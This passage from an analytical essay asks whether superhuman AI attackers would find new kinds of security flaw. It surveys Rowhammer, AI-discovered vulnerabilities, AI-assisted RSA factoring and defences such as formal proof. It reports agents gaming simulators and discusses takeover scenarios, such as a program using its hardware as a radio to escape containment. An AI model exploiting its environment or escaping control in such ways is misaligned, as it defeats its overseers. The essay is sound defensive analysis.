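The commenter anonymousaisafety, who described a career working on hardware and software systems, argued on an AI safety forum in 2022 that people make far too much of such attacks. The commenter wrote that Rowhammer in effect needs the target's cooperation. The attacker must know the target's hardware and software, know which bit to flip, and be able to run code on the target without interruption for minutes or even days. The target also has to keep running, and flipping bits in roughly the right place usually crashes a computer.

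The commenter described two kinds of system that don't help an attacker. A controller that runs only a fixed program from read-only memory gives attackers no way to run their own code. If three computers perform the same calculation and vote on the result, an attacker has to cause the same error in at least two of them at once. The commenter also observed that, eight years after Rowhammer's discovery, dozens of researchers had reproduced it but nobody had seen it used in a real attack.

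As of October 2026, there was still no confirmed use of Rowhammer in a real incident, according to *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab. An attack could go unnoticed, as the commenter conceded, because a flipped bit looks much like an ordinary memory error. But criminals and spies usually have easier methods, such as persuading someone to open a malicious file.

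Attackers also still need to run code on the target. INCIBE's record describes Phoenix as available to a "local attacker", and the 2026 attack that defeated NVIDIA's error correction needs permission to run a program on the graphics card. But this requirement gives much less protection to computers that routinely run other people's code. Cloud companies rent space on shared machines to strangers, and browsers run code from almost every website. Google considers protection against Rowhammer necessary for keeping cloud customers' data separate.

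Some attacks are now fast. Antipov reports that Phoenix flipped bits in all 15 SK Hynix modules tested and took control of an ordinary computer with default settings in 109 seconds. Others are still slow and easy to notice. When the Toronto researchers hammered part of a graphics card for a day with error correction on, they produced 11 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it missed. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until somebody reset it.

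Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes attacks announced in April 2026 that could take over a whole computer from its graphics card if a certain memory protection was off, as it is by default. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPUBreach, another attack from the same month, worked even with the protection on. It combined flipped bits with ordinary memory bugs in NVIDIA's driver, so fixing those bugs would have blocked this route to the rest of the computer.

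Defenders accept drawbacks to prevent attacks that nobody has seen outside a laboratory. In 2026, AMD released firmware that lets computers with its Ryzen processors refresh memory differently, and new versions for some motherboards turn this on by default. Antipov warns that the change can slow the computer and make manually tuned memory unstable. In *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, Jattke considers Rowhammer and Spectre a serious concern because they are exploitable in practice and hard to fix in existing devices.

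A laboratory demonstration is enough to show that manufacturers had overlooked a use for a fault they knew about. The sceptic is right that a working demonstration doesn't mean every computer is vulnerable, and that careful design can exclude the whole class of attacks. But these points concern how dangerous the attacks are, and have little bearing on whether defenders foresaw them.

### What AI systems have found in real software

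People discovered Rowhammer and Spectre. AI systems now find many security flaws too, and the best-documented ones belong to old classes. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, tested automated systems on widely used open-source software. DARPA announced in August 2025 that the finalists had found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and 18 real ones.

Developers and researchers have also described individual discoveries in enough detail to classify them. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan found a flaw in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3. That July, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found one in SQLite, a widely used database. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, and described three of them. In April, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found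 a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

| Software | AI system | What was wrong | Established class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | Big Sleep | A number was cut short to fit its storage | Numeric truncation |
| Linux kernel | o3 | One connection used memory that another had released | Use after free |
| Ghostscript | Claude Opus 4.6 | A limit was checked in one place but not in another | Missing bounds check |
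| OpenSC | Claude Opus 4.6 | Joined pieces of text could exceed the space for them | Buffer overflow |
| CGIF | Claude Opus 4.6 | Compressed data could be larger than the original | Buffer overflow |
| OpenBSD | Claude Mythos Preview | A missing limit and an overflow together caused a crash | Missing bounds check, integer overflow |

All six flaws belong to established classes, and none of the accounts describes its flaw as a new class. Finding some of them still took considerable understanding. The programmers of CGIF, which writes GIF images, had assumed that compressing data never makes it larger. Triggering the flaw required knowing how the compression method works and when it fails to save space. In OpenBSD, the crash depended on two mistakes that were each harmless alone. Both flaws are new instances of known classes, and the OpenBSD crash also combines mistakes in a new way, but ordinary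 checks on sizes and limits would have prevented both.

Six published examples are a tiny, selective sample. Most of the flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired in April 2026, so Anthropic withheld the details. The methods used to confirm discoveries also favour known kinds of flaw. Systems in DARPA's contest got credit for a flaw only if they supplied an input that made a monitoring tool report an error, and programmers write such tools to recognise known kinds of error. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors in its February work partly because they are easy to confirm automatically.

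The same tools would have missed Rowhammer because they look for forbidden memory access, and the program that Kim and colleagues wrote read only memory it was allowed to read. An AI system that proposed a comparable attack in DARPA's contest would have earned no points for it. The public record is therefore good evidence that AI systems find many familiar flaws, but weak evidence about whether they could find unfamiliar ones.

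### Factoring larger numbers with known methods

AI can also make a known attack easier without finding any flaw in a program. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product forms part of the public key. Mathematicians have long known that anyone who can factor this product can break the encryption, so the usual defence is to make it large. "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260" (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) describes how people working with AI coding agents broke the public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers twice in one month.

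The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines.

The standard formula for the running time of the number field sieve, the best published method for ordinary computers, gives a rough idea of the scale. For a number $n$, the work grows approximately as

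$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln n)^{1/3}(\ln\ln n)^{2/3}\right)$$

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis said many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys.

This attack meets both tests. The method dates from around 1990, and by 2014 American government standards required keys of at least 2048 bits for new digital signatures. Anyone still using 1024-bit keys is vulnerable to an attack that specialists have expected for decades, and AI agents have reduced the skilled labour needed to carry it out.

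## From simulator exploits to superhuman hackers

AI agents have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, but the unknown-unknowns argument predicts attacks of kinds that nobody has conceived of. Writers seldom set it out in full. When they support it with stories about evolved creatures and trained agents, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Optimizers have found exploits that the designers of their environments did not foresee.
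2. Those exploits were of kinds that nobody had conceived of.
3. More powerful search will find more such kinds, in real computer systems as well as in toy simulators.
4. Defenders therefore cannot prepare for a superhuman attacker.

The first premise is well supported, since designers did not expect robots to shed their cells or hiders to run away with a wall. The second premise doesn't follow from the first, but the two are easy to confuse because "nobody foresaw it" can mean nobody on the project or nobody anywhere.

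The diagnosed cases don't support the second premise. Specialists had already described the class of failure behind all 16 of them, though only loosely for four. The six undiagnosed cases might include something new, but nobody can show that without knowing their causes. Without this premise, the argument has no examples of new kinds of attack from which to predict more.

A weaker argument survives:

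1. Optimizers have found exploits that the designers of their environments did not foresee.
2. The exploits with a known cause were unguarded instances of failure classes that specialists had already described.
3. More powerful search will find more unguarded instances in real systems, including some that people have overlooked for years.
4. Defenders should therefore expect an attacker to find almost any instance they leave unguarded.

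This is still a serious warning. Suppose a large program has 5,000 places where a programmer must check a length, and each check has a 99.9 percent chance of being right. The chance that all are right is $0.999^{5000}$, or about 0.7 percent. On average the program contains five mistakes, and an attacker who examines every place needs only one of them.

The two versions call for different preparations. Defenders can work through a list of known classes of attack, but they can't list attacks that nobody has conceived of. They can still be helpless against a known class, as the owners of laptops vulnerable to Rowhammer were.

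### Who relies on the simulator cases

Manuel Aráoz's *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security* comes closest to the full argument. Aráoz created OpenZeppelin, a library of tested code for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. He describes a security vulnerability as a mismatch between what a programmer intended and what the program does, and warns that "unknown unknowns" usually lead to catastrophic failures. Two of the essay's five examples are the tic-tac-toe player and the hide-and-seek agents. Aráoz infers that nobody can anticipate every way software might misbehave, especially if the software is more intelligent than its makers.

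Neither simulator case involved a new kind of failure. Box surfing was possible because the designers had left out a rule. Aráoz attributes it to glitches in the physics, but the engine calculated the motion correctly. Another example, a Google translation system that developed its own internal language, wasn't a failure.

The two remaining examples, a theft and a loss of cryptocurrency, also involve known kinds of mistake. In 2016 an attacker took about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on a smart contract, by making the contract repeat a withdrawal before it updated the balance. Aráoz explains that the developers hadn't thought of one transaction triggering many withdrawals. But programmers had publicly described this kind of bug about a week before the attack, and the company behind The DAO had announced that no funds were at risk. In 2017 a user took ownership of a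 library that many Parity wallets depended on and then destroyed it, which froze more than $150 million. The developers had left a function meant only for internal use open to everyone. A few months earlier, thieves had taken about $30 million through an exposed function in the same wallet software.

These are good examples for the weaker argument. OpenZeppelin is also good evidence against the claim that defenders can't prepare, because it gives programmers a ready-made guard against repeated withdrawals.

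Schneier's argument in an April 2021 essay depended less on the simulator cases. The essay mentions a simulated footballer that kicked the ball out of play to draw the goalkeeper away, a creature that fell across the finish line instead of running, and a robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards because its bumper sensors were at the front. None of these depends on an error in simulated physics, and the vacuum cleaner would also have avoided triggering its sensors on a real floor.

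Schneier's main prediction is about the speed, scale and scope of hacking, and the weaker argument supports it equally well. He also observed that most examples came from simulated environments because an AI needed formal rules, a goal and feedback. Most other systems were ambiguous, which he thought gave them some protection for the time being. Language models have since weakened that protection because they can work from ordinary documents. In the long run, he expected defenders to benefit more than attackers because defenders can fix a system before releasing it.

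Schneier has come closer to the stronger version elsewhere. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* presents him as arguing that AIs can devise hacks "that humans would never consider", but its example is the vacuum cleaner. Berkman Klein Center's *Autonomous AI hacking and the future of cybersecurity* (2025) quotes Schneier and his coauthors saying that the most surprising paths might be "the ones we can't imagine yet". That statement is about what might happen and isn't based on evidence from simulators.

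In *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern explains why unforeseen exploits should be common. Gwern says that a hacker ignores what a system is supposed to be made of and works with what it is really made of. The walls and speed limits in a video game are only numbers in memory, so a player who changes the right numbers can go anywhere. Permission to read a file likewise depends only on the values of certain bits. Gwern concludes that back doors "must exist unless carefully engineered away".

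Almost all of Gwern's evidence comes from people, including burglars, lockpickers and players who race through video games. The essay briefly mentions evolutionary AI as a searcher that can't benefit from people's simplified picture of a system but can't be misled by it either. One burglar in the essay couldn't reach a guarded office door, so he cut through the wall of the room next to it. Everybody knows that a knife can cut plasterboard, but the hotel hadn't thought of the wall as a way in. Gwern also quotes the magician Teller, who says that every magic secret is a minor variation on something familiar, and that audiences are fooled because nobody expects a performer to go to so much trouble. The weaker argument requires only this kind of thorough, patient attacker.

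Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, defines the stronger version most clearly in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*. He calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that we don't and can use them in plans that we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. His example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the eleventh century. That person would understand the problem of a hot house and might suggest bringing in river water, but couldn't tell that the machine in the sketch would work.

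The diagnosed simulator exploits fall well short of this standard. A numerical analyst who saw a creature twitching its small limbs and knew that the simulator used the explicit Euler method could have predicted that the creature would gain energy. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that these exploits meet the standard. He suggests that in most anecdotes about surprising algorithms, the searcher may be less capable than people overall but is looking in a part of the search space that people find hard to explore.

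Layzell's working oscillators come closer to the definition than any of the exploits, because even a simulation of the complete circuit failed to predict that it would work. But the evolutionary process didn't use any knowledge that the engineers lacked.

The evolved radio has been part of this debate for longer. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom alludes to it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. He is right that every game runs on a physical machine in a complicated world, but using computer hardware as a radio is an old idea. In 2014 researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel wrote malware that broadcast data from a computer's video cable to the FM receiver in a mobile phone, and governments had already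 been shielding computers against such leaks for decades.

Yudkowsky's case for strongly uncontainable AI therefore has to rest on two more general arguments. One is that people in the eleventh century were mistaken about what was physically possible, and we may be too. The other is that human psychology is full of weaknesses that nobody has mapped. Classifying simulator exploits does not affect either argument.

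### Would somebody have found the bugs already?

Some sceptics reject the weaker argument as well. They point out that criminals, governments and security companies already compete to find flaws in widely used software. A specialised team or program would already have found any valuable flaw within reach, and someone would have exploited or repaired it. A new general-purpose AI would also have thousands of rivals, and defenders would learn from each exploit. They expect attackers to improve gradually, without any one system getting far ahead.

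Two discoveries in the autumn of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that the valuable flaws have gone. In October, an OpenAI model found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, calls it one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI to date. In November, the security company Calif used another OpenAI model to find a flaw in Java that could give an attacker control of a server. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World*, reports that the researcher took about an hour to find the flaw and two more to develop a working attack, and spent less than $200 on AI use. Java is one of the most widely used languages in business and government, so many people already had a reason to look for flaws in it.

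A sceptic could answer that "within reach" depends on the tools available, and that people found these flaws soon after suitable models existed. That may be right, but a sceptic who says so concedes the weaker argument, because a more capable searcher then brings more flaws within reach. Sceptics also overlook flaws that somebody has found and kept secret. Some companies buy undisclosed flaws and sell them to governments, which have no reason to have them fixed.

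The number of discoveries suggests that a large stock of flaws remained. Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, endorsed a comment that 3 percent of all the critical software bugs ever recorded had been found in the previous month. The commenter estimated that a year at that pace would add about 100,000 bugs, or 26 percent of the existing total. AI is also finding serious flaws. Kovacs (2026), in the SecurityWeek article *Google*, reports that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. None of this evidence shows whether any of the flaws are of a new kind.

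The sceptics have a stronger case on gradual change. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Oracle, which maintains Java, released a fix the same week Calif disclosed the flaw. The PHP flaw came closer to causing harm. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes researchers racing to fix it while details leaked online and attempted attacks surged. Defenders benefited in both cases because the people who found the flaws wanted them fixed.

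*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* raises a different objection to the prediction that stronger search will find new kinds of attack. It argues that intelligence doesn't produce endless novelty, because it can't find what isn't there and some discoveries have to wait for experiments. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could think its way to new physics, but it has less force for computers, where experiments are quick. One attempt at Rowhammer takes only milliseconds, so a program with access to a memory chip could try many patterns of reads in a day.

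A game developer with practical experience of automated search commented on Schneier's 2021 essay that game studios already use AI to find holes in their rules, which the developer considered an obvious extension of random testing. The developer also accused Schneier of the ludic fallacy, which means treating the real world as though it had the tidy rules of a game. This is a fair objection to anyone who argues directly from simulators to real computers, including a sceptic who argues that real computers are safe because agents found nothing new in toy simulators.

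### What old failures reveal about stronger attackers

Suppose that a superhuman attacker really would use unheard-of kinds of attack. The simulator exploits might well have looked just as they do.

Most of the simulators were easy to exploit because researchers built them to run quickly and had no reason to defend them against an adversary. An agent therefore seldom had to look beyond an ordinary collision error. Search also tends to settle on the first design that scores well. Its descendants then fill the population, and any stranger exploit that might have turned up later goes undiscovered. The search methods were also weak and started with no knowledge of software.

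A small calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine a simulator with 20 flaws of known classes and five of new kinds, and suppose that search is ten times less likely to hit on any given flaw of a new kind. The chance that the first exploit it finds is of a new kind is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.1}{20 + 5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.024$$

If 16 separate searches each stop at their first exploit, the chance that all 16 exploits belong to known classes is about $0.976^{16}$, or 67 percent, even though a fifth of the flaws in these imaginary simulators are of new kinds.

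Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a change of opinion. Let $S$ be the claim that superhuman attackers would use unheard-of kinds of attack, and let $E$ be the finding that all the diagnosed exploits belong to known classes. The numbers here are illustrative and not estimates. Start with a probability of 0.5 for $S$. Let the chance of $E$ be 0.7 if $S$ is true and 0.9 if it is false. The second figure is below 1 because a simulator might contain a new kind of failure that has no counterpart in real computers. Then

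$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.44$$

so the finding lowers the probability from 50 to 44 percent. Someone who thinks the searches were more demanding would put the chance of $E$ under $S$ lower than 0.7, and would change their mind more.

| Chance of finding only known classes if $S$ is true | Probability of $S$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
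| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 |

With the original numbers, a clear example of a new kind of flaw would have been much stronger evidence. The chance of finding one would have been 0.3 if $S$ were true and 0.1 if it were false, so finding one would have raised the probability of $S$ from 50 to 75 percent. People who cite simulator exploits as evidence for unheard-of attacks are right that such an example would matter a lot, but by the same reasoning they should lower their confidence a little when the diagnosed cases turn out to be familiar.

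Applying the 0.7 and 0.9 separately to each of the 16 cases would reduce the probability of $S$ to about 2 percent, but this would be a mistake because it treats the cases as independent tests of superhuman attackers. They share a limitation, since all of them involved fairly weak searchers attacking fairly soft targets, so a seventeenth case of the same sort would add almost no evidence.

The searchers' lack of prior knowledge also has one effect in the opposite direction. Evolution has no bias towards failures that people have written about, whereas a language model trained on descriptions of buffer overflows will naturally look for them. If new kinds of failure were as easy to reach as old ones, evolution should have found some. It apparently didn't, which is modest evidence that they are harder to reach, at least in simulators.

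A better test would be to give a capable AI system plenty of time to attack software that people had proved free of the known classes of flaw, then have people examine any unexpected results. This would work only if the method of confirming discoveries didn't favour familiar kinds of mistake.

### Defences against whole classes

With 5,000 checks to get right, repairing mistakes one at a time isn't enough. A defence against a whole class of mistake removes the opportunity for it everywhere, so one careless programmer can't reintroduce it.

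Repairing flaws quickly still helps, because attackers often don't need to discover new ones. Schneier on Security's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that its models could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers using only standard open-source tools. Anthropic advised repairing known vulnerabilities quickly.

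Memory-safe languages are the most widely used defence against a whole class of flaws. A language such as Java or Rust normally checks list positions automatically and doesn't let a program use memory that it has already released. These rules would have blocked most of the AI-found flaws in Linux, SQLite and similar software. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent, as its programmers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages.

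The Java flaw shows the limit of this defence. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) traces it to the part of Java that decodes Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. To make decoding faster, developers had used processor instructions that handle many bytes at once. Java's safety checks don't cover this low-level code, and malformed input could make it overwrite neighbouring memory. Calif used the flaw to take control of several widely used applications in their default settings, in some cases without logging in. Attackers could therefore exploit an old kind of failure that people often choose Java to avoid.

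Formal proof can reach this lower level. A formal proof is a mathematical proof, with each step checked by computer, that a program has some property for every possible input. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from their compiled code, which is what a processor runs.

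OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that Anthropic converted existing fuzzing tests into exact statements of what the program must never do. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. A fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of these inputs, because their number has about 160 million digits. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. The work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including buffer overflows.

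Proof also offers some protection under the stronger argument. A bounds check blocks one kind of mistake, while a proof rules out an outcome, however an attacker tries to cause it. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, including that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that such a proof rules out every attack that would violate the property, even one nobody has thought of, as long as the attack works through the machine that the proof describes.

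Defenders would therefore not necessarily be helpless against new kinds of attack. A superhuman attacker would also have to find something that the proof leaves out, though there are several places to look. The Signal proofs contain about 6.5 million lines that a computer has checked, but they depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the processor and the properties to prove. If the description omits a requirement, the proof doesn't cover it.

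Physical hardware is another gap. seL4 is the core of an operating system, designed to keep programs isolated from each other. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on verifying it, announced in August that it had proved seL4 stops applications on a common type of processor from learning information without authorisation. The proof depends on published assumptions, including that the hardware works as specified, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing. Rowhammer breaks the hardware assumption, and Spectre leaks data through timing. Neither attack contradicts the proof, but either could defeat the security people hoped to get from it.

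Defenders can still use published assumptions to see where an unfamiliar attack would have to enter. A company that can't verify its memory chips can refuse to run strangers' programs on the machines that hold its most valuable secrets. It can also keep backups that those machines can't alter, and shut down any machine whose behavior it can't explain. Like MuJoCo's automatic reset, these measures don't require anyone to guess the attack method in advance.

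If defenders removed known classes of flaw, they would face fewer attacks, but a larger share of those attacks would be of new kinds. If the builders of the imaginary simulator repaired 19 of the 20 familiar flaws and none of the five new kinds, search would take nearly 14 times as long to find its first exploit, but the chance that this exploit was of a new kind would rise from 2.4 to 33 percent.
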